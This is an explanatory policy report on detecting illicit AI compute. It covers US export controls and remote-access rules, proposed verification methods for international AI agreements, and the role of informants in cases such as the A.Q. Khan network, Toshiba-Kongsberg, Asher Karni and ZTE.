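# Human Informants and Technical Verification in Detecting Illicit Compute

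## What illicit compute is and what can reveal it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is illicit when someone obtains, locates or uses it in breach of a law or an agreement. Most compute comes from specialized processors called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

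Regulators focus on chips because they can see and count them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centers and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Chips are also expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and developing a leading AI model takes thousands of chips.

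The United States has built much of its policy toward Chinese AI on this fact. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which American goods and technologies need an export license, approves or denies applications, and investigates breaches. It also arranges end-use checks, which are official visits to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Since October 2022, BIS has widened its controls on advanced chips in stages. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the aim as limiting the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain to develop leading AI models for both military and civilian purposes.

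The boundary between legal and illegal compute has changed several times. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to send Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Despite this change, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). An investigator who finds an H200 in a Chinese server room therefore has to establish when it arrived, and under what license, before calling it contraband.

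### Three breaches

The main worry under export controls is diversion, in which a buyer acquires chips legally and sends them on to a forbidden buyer, place or use. For example, servers might be shipped on to China when the paperwork shows them going to a hosting company in Southeast Asia. A sale can also breach the controls if the chips never reach China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May. The rewards are large. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

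An undeclared data center is one that its owner is required to report but has kept secret. Every chip inside may have been bought legally, because the offense is the concealment. This offense exists only where owners have a duty to report, so it matters more for proposed rules than for today's export controls.

The remaining breach is forbidden use of a known data center. The authorities know about the building, and the chips are there lawfully, but the operator trains a larger model than the rules allow or serves a customer they exclude. Remote rental is the most pressing case. A developer in Beijing can rent time on chips in another country over the internet without owning any. American law long permitted this. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts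 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, a new rule closed much of this gap. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents.

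According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centers that operators have networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. The licensing duty also applies when a data center changes its use after the original export. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The firm calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable, so the status of older contracts is unsettled. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that exporters now need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if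 they file monthly reports.

Instruments are poor at catching illegal remote rental of compute, because no chips move and a satellite image of the data center looks the same whoever the tenant is. Whether a rental is illegal depends on who the customer is, who owns the customer and how much compute it buys. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and the knowledge of staff who deal with the account.

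The three breaches are connected. Diverted chips, for instance, would keep hidden sites supplied. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a future AI treaty in nearly the same way, into keeping new chips from escaping control, finding hidden capacity, and stopping monitored sites from breaking the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if authorities could follow every new chip into a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement began. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips, because a small site is hard to tell from an ordinary building. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and legal and political obstacles may well limit enforcement sooner.

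### Three kinds of rule

The rule determines which breach matters and who can look for it. Export controls exist and have produced cases, but the evidence usually lies abroad, where BIS has no general power to enter buildings and depends on companies, foreign governments and a small number of its own checks.

A domestic rule would bind companies on a government's own territory. It might require them to report large data centers or get a license before a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list similar measures that recur across eight treaty proposals, including a registry of chip locations, regular reports of compute use and identity checks on cloud customers. To enforce a domestic rule, a government can use search warrants and subpoenas, and can pass laws that protect employees who speak up.

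An international agreement to limit AI training is still only a proposal. Scher and colleagues have drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and gather AI chips into monitored sites, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The difficulty specific to such an agreement is that rivals have to convince each other that they are complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list national intelligence as a workable way to check compliance, but note that third parties have trouble verifying what an intelligence agency reports.

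The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors place numbered seals on nuclear material and check them for tampering on later visits. They also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces and analyzing the dust for nuclear traces. The agency uses satellite images to verify states' declarations and plan visits, and its analysts read the open scientific literature. It can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish one itself.

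### Human, technical and documentary sources

A human source is a person who knows of a breach and reports it, such as a recruited agent, a whistleblower, a defector or someone who phones in a tip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from finance, in which three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of up to $58 billion a day in customer funds at Merrill Lynch. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million under a US program that pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information brings in.

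Technical verification means checking compliance using measurements or devices, such as satellites, samples, seals, power meters or signals from the chips. For example, researchers at the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

Documentary sources include invoices, customs entries and bank records. In the early 2010s an American bank filed a suspicious-activity report, a notice that banks must send the government about transactions that look criminal. The report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

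Some evidence fits two classes. If an agent carries a secret archive out of a warehouse, the evidence is a set of documents, but a person supplied it. A hacked computer is harder to classify, because investigators get in by technical means, the files they copy are documents, and an insider may have provided the password. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could spot an unauthorized data center from electricity-grid data obtained through espionage. It is sensible to record how evidence was obtained separately from the form it takes, because either can be unreliable when the other is sound. An informant may hand over forged papers in good faith, or lie about where genuine papers came from.

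### An early map of the methods

Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods by whose consent each needs. A state can use unilateral methods without the agreement of the country it suspects. Access-dependent methods require that country to let inspectors in. Hardware-dependent methods require AI chipmakers to build something into their chips. The table lists the ten methods with an evasion technique they suggest for each, and adds the class of source each method mainly draws on.

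| Method | Consent needed | Main class of source | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial imaging | None | Technical | Build underground; release heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | None | Human | Keep the organization small and secretive |
| Energy monitoring | None | Technical | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | None | Documentary | Use older or locally made chips |
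| Financial intelligence | None | Documentary | Buy through shell companies |
| Data center inspections | Suspected state | Technical and documentary | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Suspected state | Technical | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Suspected state | Human and documentary | Move the work to an unregistered organization |
| Chip location tracking | Chip makers | Technical | Fake the location |
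| Reporting by the chip itself | Chip makers | Technical | Alter the chip's built-in software |

Wasil and colleagues call the unilateral group "national technical means", a phrase that arms-control negotiators use for satellites and similar instruments. They also include whistleblowers, customs data and bank records in this group, so states acting alone have more than machines to rely on. But whistleblowing is not always unilateral. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state could block its employees from contacting anyone outside, and they suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a remedy, which would require access to those employees.

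The hardware-dependent group has a partial precedent, since Nvidia has sold graphics cards that detect whether their owner is using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But chips already in circulation lack such features, so a government would have to refit them or wait for them to wear out.

Later work has mostly added detail to this account. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They judge the human layers the most readily available and the technical ones open to evasion until much more research is complete. But they also call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is more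 hopeful about technical methods. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, without speculative advances in technology.

### From lead to action

None of these methods catches a violator alone, because catching one takes several steps. The first is a lead, the initial information that points to a particular breach. The second is confirmation, later evidence strong enough to act on. Someone must then identify the people or companies responsible, and a government or court must act against them.

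A regime can fail at any of these points. If no insider talks and no record looks odd, there may be no lead. Even with a lead, inspectors may be unable to confirm it because the suspected party keeps them out. Baker and colleagues observe that nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right.

Identifying who is responsible for illicit compute often requires different evidence from finding the chips. The remote-access rule, for example, depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction. Satellites and power meters cannot measure that, but an email or a colleague who was present can reveal it. Because of shell companies, investigators may also locate every chip and still not know who owns them.

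Even a well-proved case may end without consequences. Wasil and colleagues separate enforcement from verification, and suggest that small-scale chip smuggling should draw a milder response than an illegal training run. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and Stan lists the possible penalties: import restrictions, new license requirements and placement on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. Whether Washington would use them against a friendly government such as Singapore's depends on politics. Acting on a human source's information can also expose the source, and an intelligence service may prefer to wait and learn more.

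To compare insiders with instruments fairly, one has to ask in each case which source gave the lead, which confirmed it, which identified the culprits and which prompted a government to act, because these can be different sources.

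## Agents inside a supply network: the A.Q. Khan case

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, also ran a smuggling network that sold nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Insiders gave some of the earliest warnings about him in the 1970s, and agents inside the network helped bring it down in 2003 and 2004. Governments held good information for years before they acted on it, so the case is relevant to both what insiders can find out and how long officials should wait before acting on what they learn.

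The network's main product was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the common kind. Each centrifuge has about a hundred parts, and a plant needs thousands of machines, so a secret buyer has to rely on many workshops, shippers and middlemen.

### Warnings in the Netherlands

In May 1972, Khan took a job at FDO, a Dutch laboratory that worked for the European enrichment consortium Urenco. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs, which he was translating. Dutch intelligence was already watching him because he kept asking technical questions unrelated to his work. In October 1975 FDO moved him off enrichment, and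 on December 15 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had also become suspicious of Khan. The Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry, is the fullest official account of his warnings and separates what the records support from what he later remembered. In 1975 he twice phoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The lawyers could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor, but spoke guardedly because the supervisor got on well with Khan. He gave specifics only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, when he told the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, that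 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings and had offered him free tickets to Pakistan.

In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch House for Whistleblowers concluded that his dismissal was probably connected to his reports about Khan. The interior minister expressed regret in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022), but found no wrongdoing by the government and offered no compensation.

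Veerman's later recollections are less dependable than his original warnings. He remembered about 30 interviews with the BVD and the police, whereas the BVD's files show three. He also said that FDO had told him to burn Khan's letters. That story appears in a 1979 BVD report and in a 1980 police record cited in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Beslissing op klacht*, but Veerman was the source for both, so neither confirms the other. The ministry is not a neutral judge, because its minister was responsible for the BVD.

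Dirk van Delft, whose book on the affair the lawyers consulted, doubts that Khan would have been stopped if managers had listened, though he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD could have stopped him. The security service had its own suspicions before Veerman's detailed report, which suggests that the problem was more the lack of a decision to act than the lack of a lead. Laufer writes that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep monitoring him, but he gives no source. He also dates these episodes to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan lived in Pakistan and the Dutch could have arrested him only if he traveled. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

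### Hints between 1987 and 2000

Khan used his European suppliers to equip Pakistan's enrichment plant. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed and selling the surplus abroad. According to Laufer, Western intelligence services missed this completely because they believed Khan was working only on Pakistan's bomb.

From 1987, Khan's laboratory published papers on advanced centrifuge design. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes these papers as among the first hints that he was willing to spread sensitive knowledge. By the early 1990s, Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge program, but they did little about it.

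In 1995, weapons inspectors in Iraq found a memo that came close to describing Khan's whole business. It recorded an offer he had apparently made in 1990 to sell Iraq a bomb design and route European materials through a company he owned in Dubai. The Iraqis had suspected a sting and turned him down. Investigators never settled whether the memo was authentic, and no one followed the trail to Dubai in time to stop the sales to Libya.

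The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning of Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. But Laufer writes that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Pakistan's strategic importance ensured that Washington would impose no meaningful sanctions.

### How the agents got in

Albright and Hinderstein write that US intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. The best official evidence is *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a US commission that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The commission compared what agencies had believed about Libya with what inspectors later found there. It concluded that penetrating the Khan network had been critical to understanding Libya's nuclear program, and that information uncovered by 2000 showed centrifuge technology was on its way to the country.

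Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, reached a similar view in stages. In April 2000 it had an incomplete picture of Khan supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By March 2002 it knew he was running the network through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. In July 2002 it judged the network central to every aspect of Libya's nuclear weapons program.

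Neither government's inquiry named an agent. Journalists and scholars generally identify him as Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who consulted for SCOPE, a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, collected the evidence in Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006). The German magazine *Focus* reported in 2005 that investigators had found reports among Tinner's files that made sense only if he had written them for an intelligence service. The journalist Ron Suskind later wrote that the CIA had turned Tinner, although Lewis criticizes Suskind's book for its lack of citations. According to Swissinfo, Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich are believed to have worked undercover for the United States. The identification is credible, but it depends on press reports and unnamed sources.

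An agent of this kind needs a job that gives him access to the relevant documents. According to a Malaysian police report, Tinner oversaw SCOPE's production of centrifuge parts for Libya. A person in that post would see the technical drawings, the number of parts ordered and the shipping dates.

Recruiting someone already inside the network is quicker than planting an outsider, who would first have to win the smugglers' trust. The Tinners had that trust. Friedrich had earlier come under suspicion of supplying centrifuge-related items to Pakistan and Iraq. A history like that exposes a family to prosecution, so a recruiter can offer protection as well as money. Whether the CIA did so is unknown. The US commission kept the details of the penetration classified, so the official record does not include the terms of recruitment or any payment to the agents.

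The agent saw only a small part of the network. SCOPE made about 15 percent of the components bound for Libya, all of them stationary aluminum parts. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges. SCOPE's representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, so an ordinary employee at the factory might have had nothing to report. An insider at a single AI chip reseller might also be unable to see the rest of a smuggling route.

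Information about purchases can also mislead. In 2001 US analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, eight years sooner than they had thought in 1999. Inspectors later found the 2007 date unrealistic. The commission blamed analysts' habit of treating equipment purchases as proof that the buyer could make the equipment work, and traced this partly to the large share of intelligence that concerned procurement. Agents in the supply chain could count Libya's centrifuge parts but could not tell whether its engineers could assemble them.

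### From Malaysia to Taranto

In December 2001, B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman and Khan's chief lieutenant, signed a $13 million contract with SCOPE for 25,000 aluminum components. SCOPE shipped them to front companies in Dubai for onward shipment to Libya. Laufer counts four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, gives the closest account of what followed. The article, published in a CIA journal, draws on memoirs and on interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials, some of whom asked to remain anonymous. According to Tobey, operations inside the network revealed in the autumn of 2003 that the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With the consent of Germany and Italy, the ship was brought into the Italian port of Taranto on October 3,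 where officials removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts. The manifest listed the contents as "used machine parts", so a customs officer who relied on the paperwork would have had no reason to open the containers.

The seizure provided physical evidence that confirmed the secret reporting, and it led to more human sources. Malaysian police questioned Tahir, who told them that Iran had paid about $3 million for an earlier consignment. In South Africa, prosecutors arrested Johan Meyer, whose company had made equipment for Libya, and his testimony led to further arrests.

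Tinner, meanwhile, had left Malaysia. *Der Spiegel* reported that his personnel file and a hard drive disappeared with him in November 2003. Suskind wrote that the drive carried technical drawings, which would make a set of documents the agent's last contribution.

Satellites and other instruments contributed less, at least on the nuclear side. The commission judged that technical intelligence had made only a limited contribution to assessments of Libya's nuclear, chemical and biological programs, though it had been more useful on missiles. In an example from Laufer, American satellites detected missile components being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane outside Pyongyang in the summer of 2001. Analysts assumed that Pakistan was supplying nuclear technology in return, but they had no hard evidence.

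The role of intercepted communications is harder to assess. The commission attributed the discovery of the *BBC China* to various collection efforts that it could not describe in public. British intelligence also learned which banks and shipping companies the network used, but it is unclear how. CIA director George Tenet publicly praised his spies in February 2004, but governments rarely reveal which calls or messages they have intercepted, so the public record may overstate the agents' contribution.

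### Libya's disclosure and Khan's fall

Libya had approached the British before the seizure. In March 2003, as the Iraq War began, Muammar Qadhafi's son Saif and the Libyan intelligence chief Musa Kusa told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about weapons programs. Talks continued through the summer without agreement on inspections. In September, Qadhafi told the CIA's negotiator, Stephen Kappes, that he wanted to "clean the file", but he bristled at the idea of inspectors.

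On October 7 a British intelligence officer showed the Libyans evidence from the ship's seized cargo, and they agreed to a visit by American and British experts, which began on October 19. The Libyans still withheld information, especially on nuclear matters. In late November Kappes and his British counterpart confronted them with more evidence. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons program and to having acquired weapon design materials from Khan. On December 19 Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons.

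The commission called the seizure a critical factor in this decision, but there were others. Libya wanted investment and an end to its isolation, and Tobey reports that an American negotiator sensed that Saddam Hussein's capture on December 13 weighed on the Libyans. The commission added that Libya's slow progress toward a bomb may have made the program easier to give up. Inspections then confirmed much of the earlier intelligence, including Libya's purchase of uranium ore concentrate from Niger in 1978. According to Reuters, the IAEA verified that Libya had dismantled its nuclear weapons project and found that Khan's network had been active in 12 countries.

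Pakistan was a separate problem because most Pakistanis regarded Khan as a national hero. On September 25, 2003, before the seizure, Tenet met President Pervez Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. "We know this because we stole them from him," Tenet said of Khan's sales. According to Tobey, the Americans expected an accusation of treason to matter more in Pakistan than one of proliferation. In early 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell warned Musharraf that Washington would soon go public.

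Khan confessed on television on February 4, 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. He said he had acted without the government's knowledge, which many experts doubted. Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but refused to let the agency's inspectors interview him.

### Success or delay?

More than 28 years passed between Veerman's first phone call and Khan's confession, and about three and a half between the British assessment of April 2000 and the seizure at Taranto. Whether officials watched for too long depends largely on which period is meant. The table divides the known sales at 2000, using dates from Laufer and from Albright and Hinderstein. The P-1 is an older centrifuge with an aluminum rotor, and the P-2 is a faster one with a steel rotor.

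| Customer | Before the network was penetrated | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 2,000 P-1 and P-2 components and sub-assemblies by 1995; 500 P-1 machines in the mid-1990s | No dated sale |
| Libya | 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more, from 1997 | Two sample P-2s and an order for 10,000 (September 2000); 1.87 tons of uranium gas (2001); a bomb design (late 2001 or early 2002); P-2 components |
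| North Korea | Probably centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers, from about 1997 | Possibly more until 2003, though Pakistan says sales stopped in 2001 |

Khan reportedly received more than $100 million from Libya alone, but his network's early help to Iran probably did the greatest lasting damage. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without that help.

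Collins and Frantz, among the harshest critics, argue in *Fallout* that the CIA dismissed the network for more than a quarter of a century. That charge only partly fits the record before 2000. The agencies had leads and failed to pursue them, and American governments had reasons to go easy on Pakistan. But if Laufer is right that the agencies did not realize Khan had become an exporter, they cannot have been letting his sales continue in order to learn more.

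From 2000 the delay was deliberate. Tenet wrote in his memoir that acting on the first scrap of evidence would have removed only the top of the network and let it grow back, whereas patience might remove it "root and branch". British officials also held off because they wanted to learn the full extent of the network and understand the programs of Khan's other customers. They acted when they judged that his activities had become too dangerous to continue.

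Waiting gave investigators names, factories and shipping routes on three continents, and let them time a seizure to coincide with the talks with Libya. In 2001 there were no such talks for an interception to influence. The network had promised Libya a plant able to make enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya could have assembled it within four or five years, but it never did.

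Tobey also writes that the CIA watched Khan so closely that he could do little harm. This is harder to accept, because Libya received its uranium gas and its bomb design after the penetration had begun. The surveillance also missed at least one delivery. In March 2004, five months after the seizure, the *BBC China* arrived in Libya with another container of P-2 parts, and Qadhafi told the Americans about it. Watching a network is reasonable when the watchers can stop the most dangerous deliveries or recover them later. Centrifuges can be shipped back, as Libya's were, but no one can be sure of recovering every copy of a design.

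### The Tinner files

Copies of the bomb design turned up elsewhere. German authorities arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and Swiss investigators found plans for building nuclear weapons in his family's files. The plans had come from Khan's network. In July 2006, the US attorney general told the Swiss justice minister what they were.

On November 14, 2007, the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of all the evidence seized in the case. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary body that oversees Swiss intelligence, found the order disproportionate. The cabinet had known that it would probably end the prosecution. The cabinet had also spent 16 months considering the risk from the plans, with no serious security alert in that time. The examining magistrate, who opened his inquiry in March 2008, never saw the originals. When he asked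 the federal police to help him find copies, the head of the Federal Office of Police told them to refuse. Claude Janiak, who led the parliamentary body, said the government had acted under pressure but did not elaborate, according to Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*.

Part of the evidence survived through a clerical accident. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a forgotten copy of the police report in an archive, along with 39 binders of attachments. An IAEA expert sorted the papers, and 24 binders reached the magistrate in May 2009, according to the Swiss parliament's control committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen, 2010). The cabinet continued to withhold the documents on uranium enrichment and weapon design.

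The United States wanted the weapon plans out of Swiss hands, but it did not ask Switzerland to choose between keeping them secret and holding a trial. According to the Swiss oversight body, Washington suggested that a nuclear-armed state take custody of the plans on terms that guaranteed Swiss prosecutors access to them. The Swiss cabinet never considered the offer.

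## Employees and companies who report illegal exports

The agents inside Khan's network reported to intelligence services, but most people who expose illegal exports are clerks, engineers, salespeople or lawyers who notice something wrong at work and tell an employer, a regulator or a reporter. The goods are usually dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, so the breach often depends on a false statement about what an item can do or who will receive it.

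An engineer who knows a machine's real specifications, a sales manager who knows the customer, or a shipping clerk who sees the final address may be able to spot a false claim about an export. A report from any of them is only a lead, and investigators still need the contracts and emails behind it, and usually proof that the exporter knew the truth. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, explains that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of positive knowledge. Insiders can often supply that evidence.

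### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large milling machines that could cut ship propellers along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computerized controllers. CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western allies' export controls, barred sales of such machines to the Soviet bloc because they could make smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine got them past the Japanese trade ministry by describing them as a simpler model that needed no CoCom approval. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983.

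Hitori Kumagai knew about the deal because he worked in Moscow for Wako Koeki, the small trading company that helped arrange it. In December 1985, after falling out with the firm, he wrote to CoCom and described the sale. CoCom passed the matter to Tokyo, where the trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial, partly because of the same false description that had won export approval.

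The case revived because the United States kept pressing Japan, and because Norwegian police could examine Kongsberg's side of the transaction. Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in May 1987, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned that July. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave the two executives suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties that year, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm, and federal purchases from the parent companies, for three years.

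Kumagai's letter was the first lead in the public record, though American officials also had information from sources they did not fully disclose. His account was correct, but no one was arrested until about 17 months later. A ministry that asks only the accused company for records is likely to receive records the company prepared for the ministry. A second set of records, held in another country, made the company's denial much harder to sustain.

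### Asher Karni

In 2003 Asher Karni, an Israeli electronics trader in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from the American manufacturer PerkinElmer through a broker in New Jersey. A triggered spark gap is a fast high-voltage switch that is used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones and can also be used to detonate a nuclear bomb. The paperwork named a hospital in Soweto as the user, but the buyer was a businessman in Islamabad.

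That summer an anonymous person in South Africa told US Commerce Department agents what Karni was doing. According to the sworn statement an agent filed in court to support the charges, this tip started the investigation. The tip was specific enough for agents to check against the broker's order, which looked wrong for a hospital because a hospital would normally need only a few of the switches.

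Agents could have stopped the sale at that point, but they would have had little proof of where the goods were going, so they asked PerkinElmer to disable the first 66 switches and let the shipment proceed. They followed it to South Africa and on to Pakistan. South African police searched Karni's office in December 2003, and his emails showed that he had learned the switches needed a US export license before he turned to the New Jersey broker. American agents arrested him at Denver airport on January 1, 2004, when he arrived for a skiing holiday. He pleaded guilty that September and received a three-year prison sentence in August 2005. His Pakistani customer was indicted but stayed out of reach of American courts.

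The tipster provided the lead, the tracked shipment confirmed it, and the emails showed what Karni knew. Without the manufacturer's help, agents would have had to choose between losing the evidence and letting working switches reach Pakistan. The tipster's name has never become public, which protects the person but also means that no one outside the investigation can judge their motives.

### ZTE

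ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, sold networks containing American parts to Iran despite US sanctions. On March 22, 2012, Reuters reported that ZTE had supplied Iran's main telephone company with a surveillance system, and that the packing list, more than 900 pages long, included products from several American technology firms. This first public lead came from documents given to the reporter by someone who has remained anonymous.

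In May 2012 Ashley Yablon, the general counsel, or chief lawyer, of ZTE's American subsidiary in Texas, told the FBI that colleagues had discussed destroying records and giving investigators false answers. An FBI agent set out his account in an affidavit, which the website The Smoking Gun published in July. The publication identified Yablon as a witness against his employer while he still worked there. He later left the company and has described the episode as a heavy blow to his career.

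The informant's evidence mattered because it concerned concealment, which a packing list cannot show. The case still took almost five years. In March 2016 BIS placed ZTE on the Entity List and published two internal ZTE documents, one describing how to put separate companies between ZTE and its sanctioned customers. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. Prosecutors said it had shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licenses. After the Reuters article, it had also assigned a team to remove traces of the Iranian business from its data.

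ZTE's combined penalty was $1.19 billion, of which the authorities suspended $300 million. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. BIS then cut ZTE off from American suppliers, which nearly closed the company. ZTE paid another $1 billion that June, put $400 million in escrow and accepted outside compliance monitors.

### How export investigations begin

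These three cases are famous partly because of their dramatic beginnings, but investigations can start in several other ways. BIS takes tips through a telephone hotline and an online form. It screens the shipping declarations that exporters file, compares them with the licenses it has granted, and learns from end-use checks when goods are missing. Banks, customs officers and foreign governments pass on suspicions. Outsiders sometimes find what official systems have missed. For example, it came to light that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had supplied chips to Huawei when a research firm took apart a Huawei product.

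Companies also report their own possible violations to BIS through voluntary self-disclosures, usually in return for a much smaller penalty. In 2023 BIS announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. It also said that companies that report wrongdoing by others would receive credit in any future case against them.

Self-disclosures make it difficult to measure how much insiders contribute. If a warehouse employee tells the compliance department about a suspicious order and the company then writes to BIS, the official file records a corporate disclosure and may not mention the employee. Similarly, a bank may file a report based on a remark by a customer's bookkeeper without mentioning the bookkeeper. BIS publishes totals for penalties and end-use checks but no regular breakdown of how its investigations started, so any claim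 that most export cases begin with a tip, or with data, is an estimate.

In the early 2020s BIS had roughly 150 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad, and it completed a little more than a thousand end-use checks a year. Its budget in 2025 was $191 million. That year, according to Grunewald, a single officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Investigators suspect that AI chips are reaching China through several countries in that region. Congress has since raised the agency's funding by 23 percent, and BIS plans to hire more agents, according to *Issue Brief*, a paper on whistleblower legislation by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group.

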